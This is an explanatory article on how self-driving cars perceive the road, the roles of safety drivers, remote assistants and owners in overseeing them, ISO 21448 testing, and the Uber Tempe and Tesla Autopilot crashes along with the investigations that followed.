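# Human oversight of self-driving cars and the testing of their learned perception

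## How self-driving cars see, where people can oversee them, and what testing must find

A self-driving car can steer, accelerate and brake with little or no human input. Engineers tried radio-controlled cars in the 1920s and built the first semi-autonomous ones in the 1970s. In 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, became the first to offer the public driverless taxi rides, within limited areas. No company has yet built a car that can drive itself on every road and in all weather.

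Self-driving cars recognise the road with learned models, which are programs trained on recorded examples instead of built from rules written by engineers. These models sometimes fail in ways their makers did not foresee. Developers can guard against such failures with a person who watches the car, or helps it remotely, and corrects its errors, and with testing broad enough to find the failures before the public encounters them. How well either safeguard works depends on the kind of error and how much time remains after the car makes it.

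### From the sensors to the brake

Many robotaxis carry lidar, cameras and radar. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each adds. Lidar measures the shape and distance of things by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo also loads a detailed stored map, so that the computer can use its processing power on whatever has changed. The company calls the combination of three sensors indispensable, but it has a commercial interest in that claim because the rival approach uses cameras alone.

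The perception system turns numbers from the car's sensors, such as pixel values, distance points and radar echoes, into a list of objects, lanes and traffic signals. Its first task is detection, which means identifying a region of the sensor data as an object in the road. The detector can miss a pedestrian (a false negative) or report an object where the road is empty (a false positive, or ghost object). *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (2023) describes earlier work on a perception failure rate that includes both errors. The detector gives each candidate object a confidence score, and engineers choose the score above which the car treats the candidate as real. Lowering this threshold reduces the number of missed pedestrians but makes the car brake for shadows more often. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for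 Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that poor weather and poor-quality reflections can also cause errors in the car's model of the world if they expose a weakness in the perception software.

The sensors deliver many readings a second, so missing a pedestrian in one reading hardly matters. But a detector that misses her once may well keep missing her, because the cause, such as low sun behind her or a dark coat against a dark wall, is still there in the next readings. If each miss were instead pure chance, a detector that missed her in one reading out of ten would almost never miss her twenty times in a row.

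Next the software assigns each object a class, such as pedestrian, cyclist, car or unknown object. A wrong class causes harm at a later step, when the software uses it to estimate how the object will move. Even a familiar class can mislead. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of these cars, gives the example of a standing pedestrian who travels at 20 mph, presumably on an electric scooter. Software that expects upright people to move at walking pace would misplace that person by about 15 metres after two seconds.

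Tracking links detections from successive moments into one moving object and estimates its speed and direction. If a parked van hides the woman for a moment, the track can break, and the software may then treat her as a new object with no history and no known speed. Prediction uses the track to estimate whether she will cross or stop at the edge of the lane in the next few seconds. If the prediction is wrong, the car can keep moving toward the spot she is about to reach. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the car brakes.

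A car that brakes hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 mph. If it has to stop within 40 metres, that leaves 27 metres, or two seconds, for everything that must happen before braking begins. At 40 mph, the same 40 metres leaves about one second.

A car can perceive every object correctly and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a road worker is holding a stop sign on a stick, and the perception system correctly identifies and locates a pedestrian and a stop sign. A car that follows the ordinary rule for stop signs stops, checks for cross traffic and drives on, although the worker's sign means it should wait. Koopman uses stop signs on sticks and on school buses to show that the same object calls for different actions in different settings. Waymo describes a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision, and uses vision-language models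 (models that learn from pictures and text together) to work out what such a scene requires.

These steps are not always separate programs. Waymo reports that the industry began with separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, and has since moved to a few large models. Some developers train a single "end-to-end" network that turns camera images into steering commands. Waymo rejects the pure form of this approach because engineers cannot easily tell how such a network reached a decision. It adds an independent layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. This is a sensible safeguard against bad plans, but it helps less with bad perception. If the layer uses the same object list as the planner, it cannot check whether a path would hit a person missing from that list.

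### Why nobody can check a learned detector line by line

An engineer reviewing the program for an anti-lock brake can check each line against a written requirement, such as releasing the pressure when one wheel slows faster than the others. Nobody can write a similar requirement that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Developers instead collect images in which people have outlined the pedestrians, and training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the model's outlines agree with the human ones. A reviewer can't tell from reading those weights how the model handles people in yellow raincoats, or whether the training images had too few of them.

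Developers can still require a certain result, such as that the detector find 99.99% of pedestrians within 50 metres. But that figure is meaningful only for a specified set of pedestrians, so someone has to decide which people the set includes, what they are wearing and what the lighting is.

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for car electronics, fits this problem badly because it deals with malfunctions, meaning parts that break and systems that depart from their design. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) calls that approach "inward looking". A detector can miss the woman even when all the hardware works and the code runs as its programmer intended. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) therefore published a companion standard in June 2022, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It defines this kind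 of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sorts these into incomplete requirements and technical limitations. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. In the example, the low sun is the triggering condition and the camera's weakness against glare is the insufficiency.

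ISO 21448 lists the inability to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to varying sensor input as causes of danger. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the standard marks both as especially relevant to machine learning. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains that the standard's forerunner aims to reduce unsafe situations until the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 likewise does not require an error-free detector.

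### The places a person can occupy

A person can guard against the remaining errors from several positions, which differ in duty and above all in time.

| Position | Who has to deal with an error | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver: a trained employee in a test car | The safety driver, within a test programme for which the company answers | Whatever the road leaves: about two seconds at 30 mph with 40 metres to go |
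| Supervising owner: the driver of a car with a supervised driving system | The owner, who remains the driver | The same, possibly with no warning |
| Remote driver: a person elsewhere who steers and brakes over a data link | The remote driver | The same, less the delay on the link |
| Remote assistant: a person elsewhere who answers the car's questions | The software keeps control; how far the assistant answers for the advice is in dispute | No fixed limit once the car has stopped somewhere safe; otherwise what the road leaves |
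| No one | The software, with the company behind it | No human time at all |

The best-known classification of these arrangements comes from SAE International, an engineers' association that sets standards for vehicles. Its six levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere). SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles the design gives the person and the system, though people often read them as grades of skill.

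Human oversight changes at Level 3 and again at Level 4. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while the person in the seat supervises. A chart reprinted in SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), states, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* adds that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its limits, and the person must respond when it requests help. According to SAE International (2016), a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, which gives the person some time to respond. That figure is imprecise and covers only failures the system detects. At Level 4 and above, the system must bring the car to a safe state, usually a stop, without relying on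 anyone.

The safety driver does not fit neatly into this scheme. A prototype may have a Level 4 design while the employee in its seat does what a Level 2 owner does, because the design is not yet trusted. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and his colleague Beth Osyk (2019) treat the risk to other road users as a product of the software's failures and the driver's failures to correct them. They hold that a credible safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence, has to show that the driver is alert and can respond in time, that the driver handles failures adequately, and that the failures are of a kind a person can supervise. The last condition depends on the software, because even an attentive driver can do little if the car swerves toward a cyclist with half a second to spare.

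CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) reports that SAE distinguishes a remote assistant, who can tell the car where to go when it is stuck but does not take over the driving, from a remote driver, who takes over all of it. Delay on the data link matters far more for the remote driver. At 30 mph, the car travels four metres during a 0.3-second lag, and a dropped connection leaves it with no driver unless the software can bring it to a safe stop.

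According to Koopman, assistance works only if the software detects that it cannot handle a situation and reduces the danger, usually by slowing or stopping. It must then reach a skilled assistant who is free, understands the scene, and has the authority to act. The first step is the weak point, because a car can request help with a road sign it cannot read but won't request help with a pedestrian it has not detected.

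Koopman and the operators disagree about what remote assistants are responsible for. By his account, companies insist that assistants have no safety role because the software makes the final decision and can reject bad advice. He replies that anyone whose advice changes what the car does is involved in its safety, and that a machine cannot be held accountable in the assistant's place. ISO 21448 gives him some support because it covers remote assistance wherever it can lead to a hazard. Koopman seems right that assistants are involved in safety, but this does not settle how much blame belongs to an assistant who had a poor video picture and a few seconds to decide. He himself would hold people accountable only for harm they could have avoided.

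### What testing must find

The operational design domain sets the boundary for testing. It consists of the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which the developer designed the system. A robotaxi's domain might be city streets in one metropolitan area, without snow. This limit makes the task smaller, but the car must also be kept within it, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* observes that this job falls by default to the automated system. If the domain excludes fog and fog forms during a trip, software with no driver to call on must detect it and get the car out of the way.

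Inside the domain, the developer looks for edge cases. In older engineering usage, an edge case was an extreme value or a boundary condition. For learned systems, Koopman defines it as anything that training did not cover well enough, whether or not people find it strange. An elephant on a city street is an edge case, but so are people in yellow clothes if the training images included too few of them. Testers therefore have to discover which ordinary things the model handles badly, because they cannot list the edge cases by imagining odd events.

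To structure this search, ISO 21448 classifies situations, which it calls scenarios, by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead the car into hazardous behaviour. The following examples are invented. An adult on a marked crossing at noon, for whom the car always stops, is a known and harmless scenario. A pedestrian with low sun behind her is a known and hazardous scenario once engineers have found that the cameras miss her. A man carrying a ladder on his shoulder is an unknown and harmless scenario if nobody thought to test it and the car would brake correctly. A child in a cardboard robot costume is an unknown and hazardous scenario if nobody thought to test it and the detector would mistake the child for a box.

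Developers must shrink the two hazardous groups as far as possible, and each group needs different tools. For a known hazard, the developer can estimate the risk directly and then act on it. The measures ISO lists include modifying the system, restricting its functions and handing over authority. For the low sun, that could mean retraining the detector, keeping the cars parked at sunset or giving control to a person. Human oversight is therefore one of the standard's remedies, and the developer has to show that it works, as with any other remedy.

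Developers cannot estimate the unknown hazards directly. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that developers have to argue statistically, from tests that represent real traffic, that few enough remain. One method is to vary the features of a scenario, systematically or at random, and see where the car fails. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and stop testing at quite different points. ISO is preparing a second edition, which had reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

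The number of scenarios is a poor guide to when to stop testing. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the risk from a group of scenarios depends not only on how many it contains but also on how often each occurs and how severe the outcome is. Removing a hundred rare hazards may reduce risk less than fixing the car's failures in low sun, which recurs every clear evening.

Even so, no test programme will find every hazard. Koopman thinks cars cannot in practice be trained on enough edge cases for real roads, so he expects remote assistants to remain. Waymo agrees that nobody can find every edge case by driving, but places more emphasis on simulation in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. Engineers can then study some of the rarest events before cars meet them on the road. The two positions are compatible, and Waymo uses both simulation and remote assistants.

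The person in the car also contributes to the testing. ISO 21448 calls for monitoring after release, and Reichenbächer and colleagues give the example of a recorder that captures unexpected takeovers by the driver. Each recording can move a scenario from the unknown group to the known one. A company that removes the driver loses this source of data and must find another.

### Two factors in one product

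A simple formula joins the two safeguards. Let *f* be the number of failures per mile that testing has left in the software, counting only those that would hurt somebody if nobody stepped in. Let *p* be the probability that the overseer misses such a failure, or responds too late or wrongly. The number of harmful failures per mile is then

*h* = *f* × *p*.

With no overseer, *p* equals 1 and testing carries the whole load. The following numbers are invented.

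| Stage | Failures left in (*f*) | Overseer misses (*p*) | Harmful failures (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Improved prototype | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 5 | 1 per 50,000 miles |
| Mature system | 1 per 1,000,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 1 per 2,000,000 miles |
| Mature system, no overseer | 1 per 1,000,000 miles | 1 | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |

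From the first row to the second, the software fails a tenth as often, but the car becomes twice as dangerous because the overseer misses twenty times as large a share of the failures. In general, harm falls only if *p* grows by a smaller factor than *f* shrinks. Koopman and Osyk argue that this is a real difficulty for road tests because human ability varies nonlinearly with the failure rate, and a supervisor's task gets harder as the software matures. The usual explanation is that people stop watching a machine that rarely fails, as a safety driver did before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

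The second factor can also rise when the overseer's attention does not change. Suppose an early prototype has 1,000 failures per million miles. In 900 of them the car drifts slowly out of its lane, and the driver misses one in a thousand of these. In the other 100 it fails to brake for a pedestrian, and the driver misses one in ten. That makes 0.9 plus 10, or 10.9, harmful failures per million miles, and the driver's overall miss rate is about 1%. If the developer then fixes every slow drift, failures fall by 90% but harmful failures fall by only 8%, and the driver's miss rate rises to 10% because only the fast failures remain. Common failures are the easiest for tests to find. When they are also the easiest for a driver to catch, testing mostly removes failures that the driver would have caught anyway.

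The formula leaves out the harm an overseer can do by grabbing the wheel for no reason or giving a waiting car the wrong answer, when the software would not have failed on its own. This harm needs its own term, added to the product, which grows with the number of times people intervene.

The number of failures the public experiences each week also depends on how many miles the fleet drives. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars drive more than 4 million miles every week. At that mileage, the fleet encounters a situation that arises once per million miles about four times a week, or some 200 times a year. Waymo equates the 220 million driverless miles in its analysis with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, or somewhat under a million miles each, so one human driver would encounter the same situation about once in a lifetime. If such situations arise at random, a developer who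 drives a million test miles before launch has a 37% chance of never encountering this one. After launch, a fleet of Waymo's present size would encounter it, on average, within two days.

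## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: a safety driver in the seat

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driving itself along Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the Volvo with its own driving software and was testing it with a safety driver in the seat. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign legal blame.

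The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away, and the software tracked her until the collision. The software failed in the later steps of classifying her and predicting her path.

### From detection to impact

The table combines the car's own log with the video of the safety driver.

| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path | Other events |
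|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | | Safety driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her; car travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane | |
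| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; a one-second wait begins |
| About 1 | | | Safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
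| 0.02 | | | Safety driver turns the wheel |
| 0 | | | Impact at 39 mph |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions.

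Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but most times the software changed her classification, it treated her as a new, stationary object. When it kept a classification long enough to use her movement, it also assumed that her goal was to follow the lane, and predicted that she would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car. None of its predictions placed her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

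The software could recognise pedestrians, but it assigned them the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk. Away from crosswalks, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it could still predict a crossing from a person's measured movement if it had continuously classed the person as a pedestrian. It never classed Herzberg as one. The lack of a rule for jaywalkers would therefore have mattered less if the software had consistently classed her as a pedestrian, and its changing classifications would have mattered less if it had kept her past positions.

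The wrong predictions left the car too little time to brake. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full force. Based on the recorded speeds, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits. It was still nearly 50 metres from Herzberg when the software first classed her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left enough room to stop.

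By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time within its braking limits, which Uber's design treated as an emergency. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression, because the company feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the safety driver was supposed to take over, although no alarm told her that the second had begun. If permitted braking could still prevent the collision when the second ended, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the speed of impact.

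Removing the one-second wait alone would have changed little. By a rough calculation, braking at once would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35, because the brakes would still have been building up force at impact. After the crash, Uber removed the wait, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and let the car brake to make a collision less severe. With these changes, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 23 mph even if it had recognized the danger just as late, and most pedestrians survive an impact at that speed.

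The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 versions that varied how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

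### The person in the seat

With the Volvo system off and hard braking restricted, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was the main protection in an emergency. She had completed three weeks of training and had covered the route 73 times with the software engaged. Uber required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. During this trip she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she looked at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to report events, but its log recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

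An attentive driver could probably have prevented the collision. The NTSB estimated that a driver had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. In the dashboard video she appears only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found it much brighter than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the car saw a colleague in dark clothes from 194 metres away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, so the test probably overstates how far away a driver would have seen Herzberg, but the streetlights did provide some light to see by.

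Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars with the same staff. The driver now had to look away from the road briefly to note each event. According to Fortune (2019), the change came less than five months before the crash, and companies such as Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, used two people. A second person can shout a warning, and would have discouraged the driver from watching television. Uber could still argue that it had not removed a safety measure, because the second person's job had been to record data.

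Uber had a camera pointing at every driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber's policy called for dismissal, but the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

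These recordings could have given Uber an early estimate of how often its safety drivers would miss a failure (the factor *p* in the formula above). Dangerous software failures are too rare to measure this quickly, but a camera continuously records whether the driver is watching. One evening's video can show a manager that a driver looks down for a third of the trip, and such a driver will miss many sudden hazards.

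### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

Eighteen other drivers had broken the phone rule, which suggests that the job itself was part of the problem. Psychologists have studied such jobs since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The Cambridge psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance and the volunteer had to press a key. In results published in 1948, volunteers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in later half hours. This decline, known as the vigilance decrement, disappeared when volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

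A safety driver has more to look at than Mackworth's volunteers, who watched a blank dial, and this probably helps. But the driver may wait days for a failure that matters, whereas the volunteers had 24 signals an hour. Before the crash, Uber let its drivers work for up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break. It later cut this to two hours, still four times as long as Mackworth's shifts.

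In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators of industrial plants, argued that automation leaves people with the work they do worst. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People cannot stay attentive for long when almost nothing happens, and they lose the skill of controlling the process without practice. Yet operators have to take over when conditions are abnormal and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

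Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested part of this argument in 1993. Volunteers performed two flight simulation tasks by hand while an automatic system watched the engine instruments. They caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. In a further experiment, volunteers who only had to monitor the system caught nearly all of its failures. The researchers called the effect complacency. The study gives some support to the criticism of Uber's tablet, because complacency appeared when people had other work to do.

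The NTSB describes Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of such complacency, which seems only partly right. Mackworth's volunteers were trying to pay attention and failed. Vasquez placed the phone in the console before she left the garage, and planning to watch a show is not a lapse of attention. Complacency may explain why the plan seemed safe to her. She had driven the route 73 times, and each uneventful trip gave her reason to think the car could manage without her.

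Other experiments have measured how long people need to regain control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people riding in a simulated automated car at 70 mph to take over when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were generally slower when they had been busy with another task. A review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or similar device. Even the average would have used up most or all of the two to four seconds available on Mill Avenue. These studies usually measure the time from an alarm, but in Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, so the driver had to notice the danger on her own.

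Watching the road does not guarantee a response either. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo reported in 2018 on 76 people who each supervised a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. At the end of the drive, the car approached a stationary car or a large bag in its lane and did not brake. Twenty-one of the 76 hit the object while looking at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Some had apparently expected the car to deal with it. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze would have detected Vasquez's inattention but would not have flagged most of those 21 drivers.

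### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the moral and legal blame for such accidents falls on the human operator, as the person nearest to the accident, even when the operator had little real control. In her account, this protects the technology and the company behind it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She developed the idea from cases including the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots then lost control of the aircraft.

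In March 2019 prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They later charged Vasquez, the safety driver, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. No one at Uber who had approved the braking rules or the move to a single driver was charged.

The NTSB spread responsibility more widely. It found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced them to a poor safety culture. At the time, Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The board also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine, and the Arizona transport department's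 weak supervision of testing.

Elish's argument fits Tempe only in part, because Vasquez had more control than the term implies. She had a clear view, working brakes and enough time, and she broke a rule she knew. The argument would fit better if she had been watching the road and had frozen for two seconds, as some drivers did in Volvo's experiment. Elish is more persuasive on the division of blame. Uber chose to rely on the driver's attention instead of automatic emergency braking, had good evidence that some drivers were on their phones, and seldom checked the camera footage. Punishing Vasquez may deter other drivers from streaming television, but it does nothing about Uber's decisions. Removing the driver at least makes it harder to shift blame in this way, as in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi with no one in the driver's seat injured a pedestrian in San Francisco.

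### The case for keeping safety drivers

Defenders of safety drivers reply that Tempe shows what happens without proper supervision, and that trained and monitored drivers have supported millions of test miles. The best evidence comes from Waymo, which in 2020 published its record for 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, nearly all of them driven with a trained person behind the wheel. The cars were involved in 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects. Waymo also simulated what the cars would have done if the safety drivers had not taken over and found 29 more contacts, so by this estimate the drivers prevented 29 of 47.

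Waymo reported these figures itself, and the 29 prevented contacts occurred only in its simulations. The other 18 do not show how often the drivers failed, because in many of them another vehicle ran into Waymo's car and a person at the wheel could have done little. Still, the record is evidence that people can sometimes supervise a capable machine. Waymo selected, trained and monitored its drivers, so the record is only weak evidence about untrained owners, such as those who supervise a Tesla.

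Uber adopted similar measures when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also restricted its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, which gave the driver more time to act. The NTSB said the second person and the monitoring began to address the problem. No comparable record shows how well these measures worked, but each deals with a weakness that the crash exposed.

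The defenders have the stronger case on Tempe. Koopman and Osyk require that failures be of a kind a person can supervise, and this one left an attentive driver enough time to react. The driver wasn't paying attention, which Uber had the means to check.

### Tests that would have exposed the fault

Uber could also have found the fault before it needed the driver to compensate for it. The company knew that pedestrians often cross away from crosswalks. Its drivers met them routinely, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for them. Jaywalking was a known scenario in the terms of ISO 21448, and a few modest tests would have shown that it was hazardous.

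The most direct test would have been to send a dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed road at night in front of a car controlled by the software. Thatcham ran much the same test on the standard Volvo after the crash. The car might have passed a single run because the software happened to classify the dummy correctly, so testers would have had to vary the dummy's clothing, speed and angle, and what it was pushing.

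Engineers can run a cheaper test without a car. They take the recorded track of any object that moves steadily across a road, change the object's class halfway through, and check whether the predicted path continues in the same direction. Uber's software would have failed every time, because it was designed to discard an object's past positions when its class changed.

Uber's fleet had also travelled the route about 50,000 times. Engineers could have searched recordings of those trips for objects whose class kept changing, and compared each object's predicted position two seconds ahead with its actual position. People crossing the road would have stood out, because the software would have predicted that they would stand still or move along the lane.

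The emergency rules needed a separate test, because the other three would have revealed only the errors in prediction. Testers could have simulated a pedestrian whom the software recognises too late to avoid and a driver who does nothing. The simulated car would have waited one second, sounded an alarm and hit the pedestrian at close to full speed. Uber had designed the software to do this, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether it followed its specification.

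After the crash, Uber simulated the events of that night using its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history and allowed for jaywalkers. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the moment of the actual impact. Success on the one case that prompted the repair is weak evidence that the software would handle other cases. However, Uber was able to reproduce the situation on a computer, without putting anyone on the road.

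## Tesla: owners, front-seat monitors and remote drivers as supervisors

Since 2015 Tesla has sold cars whose owners supervise the software from the driver's seat. In June 2025 it opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the front of each car, and in 2026 it began running some robotaxis without one. It also has office staff who can drive a stuck robotaxi remotely.

Owners are by far the largest group of supervisors, and unlike Uber's safety drivers they have no employer to train them or check on them. They supervise two products. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes, turns at junctions and stops at traffic lights. The owner remains the driver when using either system.

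### Three trucks across the road

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was using Autopilot on a highway near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across his lanes. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), his Model S hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it. The impact sheared off the roof and killed Brown. The car had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but neither activated. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor Brown had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. Carmakers had designed the automatic brakes of that period mainly to prevent rear-end collisions, not crashes into the side of a trailer.

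According to reconstructions of the crash, Brown had between seven and ten seconds in which he could have seen the truck. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of his trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods. Tesla had advised owners to use Autopilot only on limited-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but the software would run on any road with adequate lane markings.

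The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a similar crash in March 2019, when a Model 3 using partial automation struck a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. In July 2023 a Model Y hit the side of a turning truck in Warrenton, Virginia. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla had changed its sensors and software since the 2016 Williston crash, which had made a trailer across the road a known hazard. But it still let owners use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, where they remained the last protection against that hazard.

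### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States and can press a carmaker to recall its cars, opened an investigation of Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas ran into parked emergency vehicles. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that investigators reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489 and kept 467. They excluded crashes mainly because there was too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use.

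In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. In another 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road. In the remaining 111, drivers had apparently switched off the automatic steering without realising it.

Those 111 crashes came from the way Autopilot responded when a driver turned the wheel. The automatic steering resisted the driver, and a firm enough pull switched it off while the speed control stayed on. A driver could therefore correct the car slightly, assume that it was steering again and drift off the road. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, less than five seconds passed between the pull and the crash. NHTSA also tested competitors' systems, which paused their steering when the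 driver intervened and then resumed it. Supervising Autopilot thus created a new danger, which the product *f* × *p* leaves out.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
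| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

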